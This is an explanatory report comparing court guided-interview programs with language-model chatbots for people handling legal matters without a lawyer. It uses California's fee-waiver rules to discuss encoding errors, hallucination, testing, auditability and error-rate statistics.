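# Guided Interviews and Open-Ended Chatbots for People Making Legal Decisions Without a Lawyer

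## What guided interviews and chatbots are, and who relies on them

A guided interview is a computer program that asks questions from a fixed set, showing only those that apply, and uses the answers to fill in a form or give a result. American courts and legal aid organisations have offered these programs to the public since about 2000, mainly to people without a lawyer. An open-ended chatbot lets people ask anything and uses a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, to write the replies. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such chatbots familiar, and many people now ask them about the problems that courts built guided interviews to handle.

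Lawyers and court staff write every question and result of a guided interview in advance, while a chatbot generates each reply after the user asks, usually without a person checking it first.

### Deciding without a lawyer

Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, which include disputes over debt, housing, divorce and child support. Courts call a person who goes ahead without one a self-represented litigant. In *A2J Author, Legal Aid Organizations, and Courts*, Frank (2017) reported that more than 63 million Americans were poor enough for legal aid in 2015 and that there were under 5,000 legal aid lawyers, fewer than one for every 12,000 of them. In New York State, according to Frank, more than 96 per cent of defendants in consumer debt, eviction and child support cases had no lawyer. Frank worked for an organisation that makes guided interview software and was arguing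 for its use, but Cohen, a legal aid director in California, had described a similar situation some fifteen years earlier in *Technology, Community Education, Self Help and Client Empowerment*. Cohen counted 9,600 child support cases a year in Orange County, and in nearly 90 per cent of them the person who had to respond had no lawyer.

People without a lawyer make choices that a lawyer would otherwise make for them. A parent who receives a child support claim has to work out whether to respond, on which form, by what date and what to dispute. Someone seeking a divorce may need to file several forms in a particular order. Around 2001, researchers from Chicago-Kent College of Law and a neighbouring design school watched self-represented litigants in five courthouses and concluded that choosing and completing the forms was a major hurdle. If someone doesn't respond to a claim, the court can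 enter a default judgment, which means the other side wins. Court clerks see people's confusion every day but tell them that clerks cannot give legal advice.

### A fee waiver as a guided interview

Most people must pay a fee to file court papers, and those who cannot afford it can ask the court to waive it. The request is a small legal decision, but it involves most of the difficulties of larger ones. The California statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Government Code § 68632*, gives three grounds for a waiver. Applicants qualify if they receive a listed public benefit, such as food stamps or unemployment compensation (the benefits ground), if their monthly income is no more than 200 per cent of the federal poverty guideline (the income ground), or if they could pay the fee only with money they would normally spend on the necessities of life (the basic-needs ground). California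 Courts' *Ask for a fee waiver if you can't afford court fees* explains that one ground is enough.

The applicant uses a two-page form called FW-001. Item 5 has a box for each ground, and the choice of box determines how much of the second page to complete. On paper, the applicant has to follow these cross-references alone. A guided interview takes over that work. Built on the version of the form that court staff drafted for March 2026, in the Judicial Council of California's *Rules and Forms* (2026), it would run roughly like this:

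1. The program asks for the applicant's name, address, court and case number.
2. It lists the public benefits and asks which of them the applicant receives. If the applicant ticks any, the program marks box 5a, skips every question about money and goes to the last step.
3. Otherwise it asks who lives in the home and who depends on whom for support. It adds up the household's monthly income before tax and compares the total with the published limit for a household of that size. If the total is below the limit, the program marks box 5b and fills in the income items.
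4. If the total is too high, it asks about savings, property and monthly expenses, and whether the applicant wants all the fees waived, some of them, or time to pay. It then marks box 5c and fills in the whole second page.
5. It puts the answers into the form. The applicant reads the result, signs it under penalty of perjury and files it.

The final step is document assembly, in which software uses a template to turn the user's answers into a completed legal document. In a typical set-up, Frank explained, one program asks the user questions one at a time and passes a file of answers to a second program, HotDocs, which holds the template. Nevada Courts' fee-waiver interview, *Fee Waiver Eligibility Review*, opens with a warning that applicants whom the judge turns down will have to pay, which is relevant to deciding whether to apply. In Massachusetts, applicants can do the whole fee-waiver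 interview on a phone, according to MassLegalHelp's *How to fill out an Affidavit of Indigency*.

In step 3, court staff double the annual federal poverty guideline and divide by twelve. For 2026 that gives $2,660.00 a month for one person, $3,606.67 for two and $4,553.33 for three. Suppose a woman earns $3,400 a month before tax, about $2,900 after it, and receives no benefits. She lives with her young son and a roommate who pays his own way. The roommate does not count, because neither of them supports the other. Her household is therefore two people, and she qualifies on the income ground because her income is under $3,606.67.

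Even for fee waivers, fixed rules settle only part of the question. A judge must grant a waiver to someone who qualifies through public benefits. In a 2014 appeal published by California Courts, a trial court had refused a waiver to C.S., who received public benefits, because family and friends were also helping her. The appeal court held that she met the statutory requirements and that a court could not refuse her for that reason. But the statute leaves the basic-needs ground to be "individually determined by the court". A program can collect the facts a judge will want to see, but it has no rule for calculating the answer.

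### The same request put to a chatbot

The woman in the example does not need to know the term "fee waiver" to use a chatbot. She can type that she wants a divorce and cannot afford the filing fee, mention the roommate, and ask what "household" means. A guided interview would answer that last question only if its author had included an explanation.

The answer a user gets from a chatbot depends first on whether it uses a language model. *Court Chatbots* (Souza and Zarnow, 2024), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, distinguishes scripted chatbots from those that run on artificial intelligence. A scripted chatbot searches the question for keywords and returns an answer that somebody wrote beforehand. If "waiver" or "fee" is on its list, a user who types that word gets the standard paragraph on fee waivers. If she uses slang or misspells the word, she may get a request to rephrase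 or an answer unrelated to her problem. The guide lists control over the answers as the main advantage of scripts, and rigidity and slow expansion as the disadvantages. A scripted chatbot is a rule-based tool, meaning a program whose results follow from rules that people wrote in advance. Guided interviews are also rule-based, as are the legal expert systems that apply coded rules to a user's facts. A result for a "court chatbot" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which type the court used.

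A language model without documents to consult composes its reply from patterns it learned in training. That training may have included the current California form, but also older editions and the rules of other states. Massachusetts, for instance, has a benefits ground and an income ground much like California's, but its income limit is 125 per cent of the poverty guideline and applicants count their income after tax, according to MassLegalHelp's *Common questions about Affidavit of Indigency* (2025). For a household of two, that limit is about $2,254 a month. A reply that applied the Massachusetts rule to the woman's $2,900 would wrongly put her over the limit. California text from a few years ago would lead to the same mistake, because the state's limit was 125 per cent until 1 July 2022, according to Solano County Superior Court's *Fee Waiver Eligibility Changes Under AB 199*.

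The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages that match the question and instructs the model to answer from them. The quality of the answer then depends heavily on what the search finds. California Courts' plain-language guide is accurate but refers readers to the form for the income limits, so a system that retrieves only the guide has no figure to give. Terms.Law's *California Fee Waiver (FW-001)* (2026), a web page marked as updated in January 2026, still has the old 125 per cent limit. Madera County Superior Court's *Fee Waiver Packet* (2026), revised on 1 March 2026, has the correct 200 per cent on its first page, but it also includes a sample form from 2014 that shows an outdated limit of $1,215.63 for one person.

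A system can also combine a language model for some steps with fixed rules or templates for others. For example, the model might extract the woman's household size and income from her story, and ordinary program code might then compare them with the limit and complete the form.

### From courthouse kiosks to chatbots

The Legal Aid Society of Orange County, which Cohen directed, opened one of the first public guided interviews, I-CAN! (Interactive Community Assistance Network), on 17 November 2000. It ran on a touch-screen kiosk at the county's family court and at first helped parents answer child support claims, in English or Spanish. The Los Angeles Times article *Groundbreaking Kiosks Provide a Window Into Judicial System* described a user who feared making a mistake, had some trouble with the touch screen and left with a finished document after fifteen minutes. The alternative was a three-and-a-half-hour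 wait for an appointment. Planned additions included a fee-waiver module. Government Technology's *Demystifying the Judicial System* later reported that I-CAN! produced 517 documents in January 2006, 155 of them from Orange County. Cohen told the magazine that the system was meant "to compete with nothing else being available". That fairly described the choice most users faced then, but many could now ask a chatbot, so a new guided interview has to be judged against a stronger alternative.

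I-CAN! was one organisation's system, but guided interviews grew more through software that let lawyers and court staff build their own. After the courthouse study, Chicago-Kent had built a prototype for simple joint divorces in Illinois, which worked but was slow and expensive to make. In 2004 the school and the Center for Computer-Assisted Legal Instruction (CALI), a non-profit, created A2J Author (short for "access to justice"), a tool for building such interviews cheaply. Much of the money came from the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal funds for legal aid.

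Interviews built with A2J Author run largely on LawHelp Interactive, a national server that the charity Pro Bono Net began managing in 2005, according to its *Our History*. By 2017, according to Frank, there were more than 1,000 such interviews in 42 states, on subjects from name changes to eviction. Some courts built or bought their own. IAALS's *Court Compass* (2017), an inventory of court self-help programs, lists a free set of interviews in Maricopa County, Arizona, including one for deferring court fees. It also lists a statewide Arizona service that charged $6 to $15 per filing.

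Use of LawHelp Interactive has grown a good deal. Users completed more than 147,000 forms in 2009, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Online Self-Help System Gets Upgrade, New Name*. In 2013 the service ran 817,839 interviews and produced 456,272 documents, by LawHelp Interactive's own count. Pro Bono Net's *LawHelp Interactive* reports 1,069,826 interviews and 710,378 documents for 2020. CALI's *A2J Author* reports a total of more than 4 million people and 2.6 million documents across all the courts and charities that use the software.

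Courts and clerks already had scripted chatbots on their websites when ChatGPT and Google's Bard drew attention to those built on language models, which is why the 2024 guide covers both. The larger change since 2022 is that people can now take a legal problem to a general-purpose chatbot that no court or legal aid organisation chose, wrote or tested.

### Three measures

Counts of interviews and documents measure use, and a heavily used tool can still give wrong answers. Evaluating either design takes three other measures.

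The error rate is the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong. It needs a stated denominator, which might be all answers, all finished documents or all the people who started.

Auditability is how well an outsider can determine what a tool will answer, why it gave a particular answer, and whether that answer was right. It matters most to the deployer, meaning the court, agency, charity or company that offers the tool to the public and is responsible for it.

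User success has three parts that should be counted separately: whether the person finished, whether the court accepted the document, and whether the person got the legal result they sought. C.S., for example, applied for a waiver on a valid ground, but the trial court denied it. Even if a guided interview had prepared her request correctly, she would still have had no waiver until she appealed.

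### How each design goes wrong

An encoding error is a mistake made when turning a legal rule into program logic, or left in place after the law changed. Since 1 January 2026, California's income ground for fee waivers has excluded compensation for disabilities that veterans suffered in service, but the form still listed veterans' payments as income to report. In a second 2026 proposal, also titled *Rules and Forms* (2026), two of the Judicial Council's advisory committees recommended correcting this from 1 January 2027. A veteran who lives alone on $1,500 a month in wages and $1,500 in disability compensation qualifies under the statute, which counts only the wages, but the form's total of $3,000 is over the limit. A guided interview that follows the form repeats the mistake for every veteran in the same position. The committees found other places where the fee-waiver forms misapplied the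 law. One order form referred applicants to a partial payment amount that did not appear on it.

Encoding errors can be very small. The statute covers incomes of 200 per cent of the guideline "or less", while the form requires an income "less than" the printed limit. Court staff explained that rounding to the nearest cent pushes the printed limits slightly above 200 per cent. The limit for one person, however, is $2,660.00, which is exactly 200 per cent, so someone with that income qualifies under the statute but not under the form. Few people will ever have exactly that income, but a programmer still has to choose between the two comparisons.

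An input error is a wrong or incomplete answer by the user, which the tool then processes correctly. If the woman in the example counted her roommate and his $2,000 a month, the program would compare $5,400 with the three-person limit of $4,553.33 and send her to the basic-needs ground. She would have to disclose her savings and expenses unnecessarily, and a judge would have discretion to deny a request that the law entitles her to have granted. Official wording causes some of these errors. One California court reported that many applicants did not understand "payroll deductions". The instructions also have to warn people that Supplemental Security Income, a listed benefit, is not the same as Social Security.

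A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is made up or unsupported by its sources. For example, a chatbot would be hallucinating if it told an applicant that she had 30 days to pay after a refusal, when the statute gives 10 and no document it was given supported the figure. A chatbot that repeats the outdated 125 per cent limit from Terms.Law is not hallucinating, because its source does contain the figure. This mistake is closer to an encoding error, since somebody left an old rule in place, but the rule is on a web page that the deployer does not control and may never have seen.

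The remaining problem is coverage, meaning the share of users' real situations that a tool can handle. For example, someone applying to become a child's guardian needs a different California form, FW-001-GC, so an interview built only for FW-001 cannot help. The applicant loses some time if the program detects this and refers them elsewhere, but if it doesn't check, they end up with a complete but useless document.

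### Why the figures rarely line up

Published error rates for guided interviews and chatbots usually measure different things. An audit of a guided interview typically checks the program's rules against the law, or its finished forms against a lawyer's version, which leaves out everyone whose situation the program does not cover. A test of a chatbot typically grades its replies to a set of questions, so the result depends on which questions the testers chose and how they worded them.

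Evaluators also have to decide whether to blame the user or the tool for a misunderstanding. When the woman counts her roommate in a guided interview, an auditor may well record an input error and find nothing wrong with the program. When she tells a chatbot that three people live in her home and it uses the three-person limit without asking who they are, a grader may well blame the chatbot, even though the misunderstanding and the harm are the same.

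Coverage can reverse the ranking of the two tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people need help. A guided interview covers 60 of them and gets 57 right, while a chatbot answers all 100 and gets 85 right. The interview's error rate is 5 per cent and the chatbot's is 15 per cent, yet the chatbot gives 28 more people a correct answer. It also misleads 15 people, against 3 for the interview. The 40 people the interview turns away matter as much as either error rate. If court staff see them the same day, the interview is probably the safer choice. If they go home and miss a deadline, the interview's error rate leaves out most of the harm.

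## What can be checked before release in each design

A deployer choosing between the two tools in that invented comparison would want to know their error rates before release. The main design argument for guided interviews is that people write every rule in advance, so they can check them all before release. The fee-waiver rule is small enough to check in full.

### The fee-waiver rule as a decision table

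A decision table lists the relevant conditions and gives one result for each combination of answers. California's fee-waiver rule can be written as four yes-or-no questions. The letters in the last column refer to the subdivisions of section 68632, in the text on Counsel Stack. A ward is a child whose affairs a guardian manages, and a conservatee is an adult whose affairs a conservator manages.

| Applying on behalf of a ward or conservatee? | Receives a listed benefit? | Countable income within the 200% limit? | Says the fee would use up money for necessities? | Result | Provision |
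|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Any | Stop and refer to form FW-001-GC | (d) |
| No | Yes | Any | Any | Mark box 5a | (a) |
| No | No | Yes | Any | Mark box 5b and fill in the income items | (b) |
| No | No | No | Yes | Mark box 5c, fill in the second page, leave the decision to the judge | (c) |
| No | No | No | No | Explain the grounds and offer the blank form | None |

Four yes-or-no questions have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations of answers. The five rows cover 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of them, a total of 16, and no combination fits two rows. An outsider can therefore confirm in a minute, without running the program, that everyone who answers the questions gets exactly one result.

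A tester can then check each row. The benefits row needs nine tests, one for each listed benefit. The income row needs more because the limit depends on household size. Each size from one to seven people needs three tests, with incomes one cent below the limit, exactly at it and one cent above, for a total of 21. One more test covers an applicant who receives veterans' disability compensation, which the statute leaves out of income. One test for guardians and two for the rows at the bottom bring the total to 34. A lawyer could work out the right results by hand, and the deployer can rerun the tests whenever anyone changes the program.

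Tests at the exact limit are worth running because almost every other test still passes if a programmer writes "less than" where the law has "or less". The California form differs from the statute in this way. Doubling the 2026 guidelines in the Federal Register (2026) and dividing by twelve gives exactly the printed limit for households of one and four. For households of three and six, rounding put the printed limit a fraction of a cent below 200 per cent. In all four sizes, an applicant whose income equals the printed figure qualifies under the statute but not under the form. For households of two and five, rounding put the printed limit above 200 per cent, so the form's wording gives the right result. A program can avoid the problem by comparing twelve times the monthly income with twice the annual guideline.

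Every row also needs a date. The 2009 statute had the old income limit and listed seven benefits instead of nine, according to the text on Justia, so checking a result from that year requires that year's table. Sometimes it is debatable which year's figures apply. The federal government released the 2026 guidelines on 15 January, but the revised form took effect only on 1 March, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Publishers List* (2026). For about six weeks, the form in use still had the 2025 figures. The statute refers to the "current" guidelines, but it also requires the Judicial Council to publish the table of limits. A programmer has to decide whether the guidelines or the published table governs in those weeks, and should record the decision.

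When a user finishes, the program can record the answers, the row that applied and the version of the table. If the applicant or a judge later asks why the program marked box 5b, staff can find the reason and the provision behind it in the record.

### Where the table needs a judge

The fourth question in the table is about what the applicant says because the program cannot determine whether it is true. The statute leaves that finding to the court. It gives its key phrase, "common necessaries of life", the meaning the phrase had in a wage garnishment law before 2012. A programmer who looked up the old text would still have to decide whether a car payment is a necessity.

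California divides the work of deciding applications in much the same way. Under Justia's *CA Govt Code § 68634* (2024), a court may let its clerks grant applications that meet the standards, but not deny them or grant them in part. If an application neither establishes that the person qualifies nor conclusively shows that they don't, the court must hold a hearing. The court must also accept every application for filing. A guided interview that told people in the bottom row not to apply would come close to denying their applications, which a clerk may not do, so that row still offers the form.

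The designers could replace a vague legal test with a precise one, such as monthly expenses above 90 per cent of income. The program would then give consistent, testable answers, but those answers would follow a rule the designers had made up.

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) treated vague terms more cautiously in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They had turned a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a program that worked out whether someone was a British citizen. Most of the Act depends on concrete facts, such as where and when a person was born, but it also uses undefined phrases like "good character". The program assumed that such conditions held and included them in its answer. For example, it would report that Peter was a citizen if he was of good character. They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases, but decided against it for this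 program because such rules might not cover every case.

The same limit applies to current proposals for coding the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules translate easily into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. Before building anything, a deployer can therefore count the rows that end with "leave the decision to the judge". If most users have cases that fall in those rows, a guided interview can't tell them much about their chances.

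### Paths and branches

A path is one route through an interview, from the opening question to the result. A branch is one possible answer to one question. The fee-waiver table has few paths because most answers end the questioning early. If an interview asks 20 yes-or-no questions and none depends on the others, it has 2^20 paths, or 1,048,576. A lawyer who checked one path a minute would need more than eight years of full-time work to check them all.

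Testers of large interviews therefore try to follow each branch at least once. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 40 branches, and in principle two tests can cover them all, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no. Branch testing catches a question that leads nowhere or a result with the wrong text, but it can miss errors that depend on a combination of answers.

Suppose a programmer subtracts veterans' disability compensation from the applicant's own income but forgets to subtract it from a spouse's. The tester tries a veteran who lives alone and then a married applicant with no veteran in the household. Both tests pass, and together they cover every branch, but a married applicant whose spouse is a veteran gets the wrong result. Testing every pair of answers would catch this error. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 190 pairs, with four combinations of answers each, and one test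 can cover many of these combinations. Testing pairs could still miss an error that appears only with a particular combination of three answers.

Legal rules are prone to such errors because their exceptions can have exceptions of their own. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how language models handle chains of exceptions, decision trees grow combinatorially as exceptions nest more deeply, and keeping a large set of rules consistent takes manual auditing.

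Software can do part of this work. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that generates test cases for laws written in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. The tool runs the program on an arbitrary person and records each condition that applied. It then reverses one condition, calculates the details of a person who would fit the new set, and runs the program again. In the fee-waiver example, it might start with a single applicant who earns $2,000 and then generate one who earns $2,660.01. It continues until it finds no new routes through the program or time runs out. The method suits Catala programs because they contain no loops and always give the same result for the same input.

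Goutagny and colleagues used the tool on France's housing benefit rules, which take up 19,655 lines of Catala, including the legal text. It generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time. Such a tool can find crashes, gaps and contradictions without help from a lawyer. In one of their simplified examples, the normal tax rate is 20 per cent, but low-income households pay 10 per cent and those with three or more children pay 15 per cent. The tool would generate a test case for a low-income household with three children and report that two exceptions apply at once.

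It cannot work out which rate the family should pay, or whether any of the other results is legally right, because that requires someone to interpret the law. At one case a minute, checking all 186,390 would take about 3,100 hours. Government departments usually write their test cases by hand, which Goutagny and colleagues describe as slow and costly, with no guarantee that unusual cases are tested.

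### Code, specification and law

A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do. For a guided interview, it might be a decision table, a lawyer's instructions, or the official form. Testers, and sometimes mathematicians, can establish that a program matches its specification, but this does not show whether the specification matches the law.

A program that follows California's form FW-001 item by item passes every test based on the form, yet it wrongly counts a veteran's disability compensation as income. The advisory committees of the Judicial Council of California also found that many of the forms have incomplete warnings about repayment. People who recover $10,000 or more in a civil case have to repay the waived fees from that money, whether it comes from a settlement, an arbitration award or another kind of recovery, but these forms mention only settlements. An interview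 that copied the warning exactly would fail to warn someone who won $12,000 at trial.

Sergot and colleagues ran into a subtler mismatch when translating the 1981 Act's rule for newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless someone shows otherwise, the law treats such a baby as born there to a qualifying parent (a British citizen or someone settled in the country). A natural translation makes the baby a citizen unless the program can show that the baby had no qualifying parent.

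The program is written in Prolog, which treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. So if nobody knew who a baby's parents were, the program would conclude that neither parent qualified and would not find that the baby is a citizen. Under the Act, such a baby is meant to be a citizen. The program avoids this error by concluding that neither parent qualified only after someone has identified both, and by asking the user about the parents' status.

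A tester who took the Prolog rule as the specification would have found nothing wrong with the program. Sergot and colleagues recognised the error because they knew the provision's purpose. They compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can prove theorems from axioms, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". They expected anyone encoding a statute to proceed by trial and error. For instance, they had to change their own rules about parents when they reached later sections on children born after a parent's death and on couples who marry after a child's birth.

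Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, made progress on both questions, though much more on whether code matches its specification. A compiler translates the code people write into code that computers run. Using software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, they proved that the core steps of Catala's compiler preserve the meaning of what the programmer wrote. The work was useful even for a small translation, because it led them to discover that the theorem they had planned to prove was false, and they had to prove a different one. The proof leaves out some features of the language, and it does not show whether the programmer understood the statute.

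Lawyers help check that code written in Catala, a programming language for legislation, matches the law. Interviews in a French administration had found that errors get in because government lawyers write a specification in ordinary language and programmers then turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. When the specification is ambiguous, the two groups spend hours on the phone. In Catala, a lawyer and a programmer write the code together, placing the code for each paragraph of a law directly beneath its text. The language also lets them state a general rule first and add exceptions later, as laws do. Section 121 of the American tax code, for example, lets people exclude up to $250,000 of profit on selling their home, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. A programmer can write that exception where the law puts it, without rewriting the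 general rule. Four two-hour sessions were enough to encode about 15 per cent of the section.

It is less clear how well lawyers can check such code. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of section 121 and its Catala code to 18 French law graduates with no programming experience. They had planted an error in the code by changing "at most" to "at least". After a question-and-answer session, seven of the students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but five of those seven had missed the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students were reading a foreign tax code. A few ordinary test cases would probably have caught the error, so a deployer should ask lawyers to review test results as well as code.

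Another useful check is to compare two programs written separately from the same law. PolicyEngine, a model of American tax and benefit rules, is tested this way against TAXSIM, an older tax calculator, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026). Merigoux and colleagues found an error in a French benefits simulator by comparing its code with their own. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, but if they agree, both could still share a mistake. For example, two interviews built from FW-001 would make the same mistake about veterans.

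### Publishing the law as code

Every organisation that builds a benefits screener or guided interview now has to interpret the rules for itself. *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code* (Kennan and Soka, 2022) proposed that the American federal government publish its eligibility rules as code alongside the legal text, so that agencies and charities could build on one official version and states could adapt it. *Confidently Wrong* reports that New Zealand, France and Germany already have government-backed programmes for this approach, often called rules as code. It also lists visual tools that let people who draft legislation lay it out as a decision tree.

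An official version would save a lot of duplicated work, and a legal aid group could no longer get a threshold wrong by misreading the statute. But an error in the official code would reach every tool that used it. The fee-waiver forms are already a kind of official specification, and the veterans error came from them. Publication does help, because outsiders can read the code and report mistakes.

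Language models can now draft this code, which reduces the work of encoding, but people still have to check it. Models also have trouble keeping up with amendments. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites work by Prior and colleagues in which language models, asked to apply amendments to German statutes, got the text exactly right in only half of the steps. A deployer who uses a model to update a decision table should rerun the full set of tests and have a lawyer compare each changed row with the new provision.

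### Why a chatbot can only be sampled

A user can type anything into an open-ended chatbot. Choosing each word of a 20-word message from 1,000 common words gives 10^60 possible messages, though most are nonsense. The number of possible inputs is not the main difficulty in testing, since a guided interview also accepts a huge number of different incomes. Testers can deal with incomes because the program puts them all through the same comparison. If the code has a single limit and an income of $2,660 passes, every lower income passes too.

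A chatbot that answers correctly when a woman writes that she lives with her son and a roommate will probably also answer correctly if she writes that the three of them share a flat. But nobody can establish by inspecting the model that both messages lead to the same result, as they could by reading one line of a guided interview's code.

The same message can also produce different answers, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. A deployer can often turn this randomness off, which makes most answers repeatable. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change one word and, with it, the rest of the reply.

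Finally, the system can change after testing. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a newer one, and the deployer may edit the instructions or documents. Souza and Zarnow also warn of "drift", where a chatbot becomes less accurate because users' questions move away from its training data or the facts change. They describe chatbots that add users' conversations to their knowledge base and continue to learn from them. After a month, such a chatbot differs somewhat from the one the court tested.

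Scripted chatbots fall between guided interviews and open-ended chatbots in how much can be checked before release. Court staff can check every prewritten reply, but they can't check whether every question a user might type will bring up the right one.

### What a clean test can establish

Testers can only sample a chatbot's answers, so they can miss its errors. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer to a share *p* of users' questions, the chance that it gets *n* independently and randomly chosen questions all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

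Now suppose that all *n* answers are correct. Low values of *p* make that result likely and high values make it unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the formula is approximately 3/*n* for large *n*.

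| Clean tests | Upper limit on the error rate | Estimate from 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If a chatbot answers 100 test questions without an error, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its true error rate is still almost 3 per cent. At that rate, one that answers 10,000 questions a year would give nearly 300 wrong answers. One wrong answer in the 100 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 test answers without an error, which would take a lawyer 250 hours to check at five minutes per answer.

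These figures depend on several assumptions, which a court's test could easily break:

- **The testers choose questions at random from those that users will really ask.** Questions written by court staff tend to be clearer and to use the right legal terms. A sample of real messages from a pilot is better.
- **The tests are independent.** Ten rewordings of one question, or ten runs of the same one, add much less information than ten questions from different people.
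- **The grader notices every error.** If the grader also thinks that the income limit is 125 per cent, a wrong answer counts as a pass.
- **The system stays the same.** A new model, a new set of instructions or a new document collection calls for a new test.
- **The testers don't keep going until they get a clean run.** If they adjust the chatbot after each failure and then repeat the same questions, a perfect score mostly reflects the adjustments. They need fresh questions for the final test.

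The limit also applies to the average error rate across all users. If 1 in 100 users is a veteran who receives disability compensation, a random sample of 100 questions has a 37 per cent chance of including none from this group, so a chatbot could get all of their questions wrong and still pass. To establish a 3 per cent limit for these veterans, testers need about 100 questions from them alone.

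Guided interviews also need sampling, because the 34 tests don't cover input errors, such as counting a roommate as part of the household. A deployer has to watch real users to estimate how often they make these errors. If 100 users make none, the upper limit on the error rate is the same 3 per cent. The constrained design still has an advantage, because the deployer can check the rules separately and concentrate user testing on the wording of the questions.

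### What makes a chatbot easier to audit

Deployers can make a chatbot much easier to examine than a language model alone, for example by having it retrieve passages from a set of documents they choose. Staff can list and date those documents and remove an outdated sample form. When an answer is wrong, they can check whether the search found the right passage, which often determines what needs fixing. They cannot guarantee that the search will find the right passage for every wording of a question, or that the model will apply it correctly. A model might retrieve the right income limits but read the figure for a household of three instead of two.

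Citations let a user or auditor compare a chatbot's answer with its source. An auditor can check whether the source exists, is current and supports the sentence that cites it. Many users will not follow the link, though, and some would not understand the statute if they did. The last column of the decision table lists the provisions that the drafters used to write the rules, whereas a chatbot may cite a real, current source for a statement that the source does not support.

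Transcripts record what the chatbot told each person. Souza and Zarnow recommend that courts provide them, along with a way for users to follow up with staff. If a court discovers that its chatbot has been giving the wrong deadline, it can search the transcripts for the people affected and contact them, if it has their contact details. Testers can also take real questions from the transcripts for their next sample. But a transcript can't prevent the error it records, and it doesn't show why the model gave that answer. If asked for its reasons, the chatbot generates more text, which may not describe how it arrived at the reply. In a rule-based tool, the record of which row applied shows why the user got that answer.

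Some suppliers let deployers keep using the same model version, so that an update does not silently replace the system they tested. This keeps test results relevant for longer and makes complaints easier to investigate. It does not make answers identical from run to run unless the deployer also controls the randomness, and it does not keep the chatbot's knowledge current. A court that fixed its model version in December 2025 would need to add the January 2026 veterans' exclusion to the documents or instructions, then test the changed system. Suppliers also retire old versions, and the court then has to move to a new model and restart its count of clean tests.

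## How court form-filling programs have performed

Thorough testing shows that a guided interview applies its rules as intended, but not how well it will work for the public. People may give up halfway, the court may reject their documents, or a judge may deny their requests. Courts and charities mostly publish figures on use, completion and satisfaction. They rarely publish figures on rejected documents, and even more rarely on legal results.

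### New York's DIY Forms

The New York State courts run a set of guided interviews called DIY (do-it-yourself) Forms. The first went online at the start of 2007, for New York City tenants being sued for unpaid rent. Landlords brought more than 200,000 of these cases a year, 99 per cent of the tenants had no lawyer, and each tenant had five days to answer. *The Case for Court-Based Document Assembly Programs* (Klempner, 2014) reports that by 2012 the courts offered 24 interviews, on matters such as child support, small estates and name changes, and that users produced more than 100,000 documents with them that year. Klempner was chief counsel of the court office that built the interviews, and was urging other courts to build their own.

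The number of documents produced is a poor guide to the number of people helped, because one person may need several forms and some documents are never used. *Forms & Filing Processes*, a toolkit from Stanford Law School's Filing Fairness Project, projected that more than 140,000 people in Michigan would prepare over 500,000 forms with guided interviews in 2023. In *Document Assembly Programs Best Practices Guide* (2017), a manual for court staff, Klempner warned that a significant number of assembled documents never reach a court, which makes such totals "highly inflated if used to establish usage". Klempner recommended counting the documents that clerks receive from the programs and dividing by all filings from people without lawyers. Clerks need to be able to recognise these documents when people file on paper, so Klempner suggested printing a label in the footer.

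Users who answer the courts' survey are very satisfied. Of the more than 20,000 people who responded in 2016, 98 per cent said the questions were clear and 95 per cent said the program had saved them time. In the first nine months of 2013, 12,269 of the 12,925 people who answered the question about time (94.9 per cent) said yes.

The way the courts collect the surveys explains some of this. The program prints a short questionnaire after the court papers. The user hands it in when filing the papers, and a clerk sends it to the office that runs the programs. Someone who gets stuck partway through the program never sees the questionnaire, which Klempner gives as a reason the comments are always so positive. Many people who finish don't return it either. The courts received 13,518 surveys in those nine months of 2013, or about 18 for every 100 documents if users were still producing documents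 at the 2012 rate.

Users can also find a question clear and still answer it wrongly, as the woman with the roommate probably would if asked about the size of her household. They cannot report a wrong rule in the program unless they know the law well enough to notice it.

The replies also come largely from people who had court staff nearby. In 2013, 16,755 users said where they had used the program, and 5,740 (34 per cent) had used it outside a courthouse. In the first nine months of that year, 73 per cent of those who said how they had heard of it had learned of it from court staff or from a poster or card. People who file in person are probably more likely to return a paper survey, so the share who used the program outside a courthouse may be higher. Even so, if a charity puts an interview on its website and offers no other help, its users may be less satisfied than New York's.

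### How New York tests and updates its interviews

Before releasing a program, staff look for dead ends, check what happens when a user goes back to change an answer, and confirm that every answer appears in the right place on the form. Lawyers, clerks and judges review the finished documents. Staff also watch silently as litigants use the program in the courthouse, note where they pause, and ask about it afterwards. A plain-language editor then simplifies the text, and more lay people try it. Staff test the program again after each round of changes.

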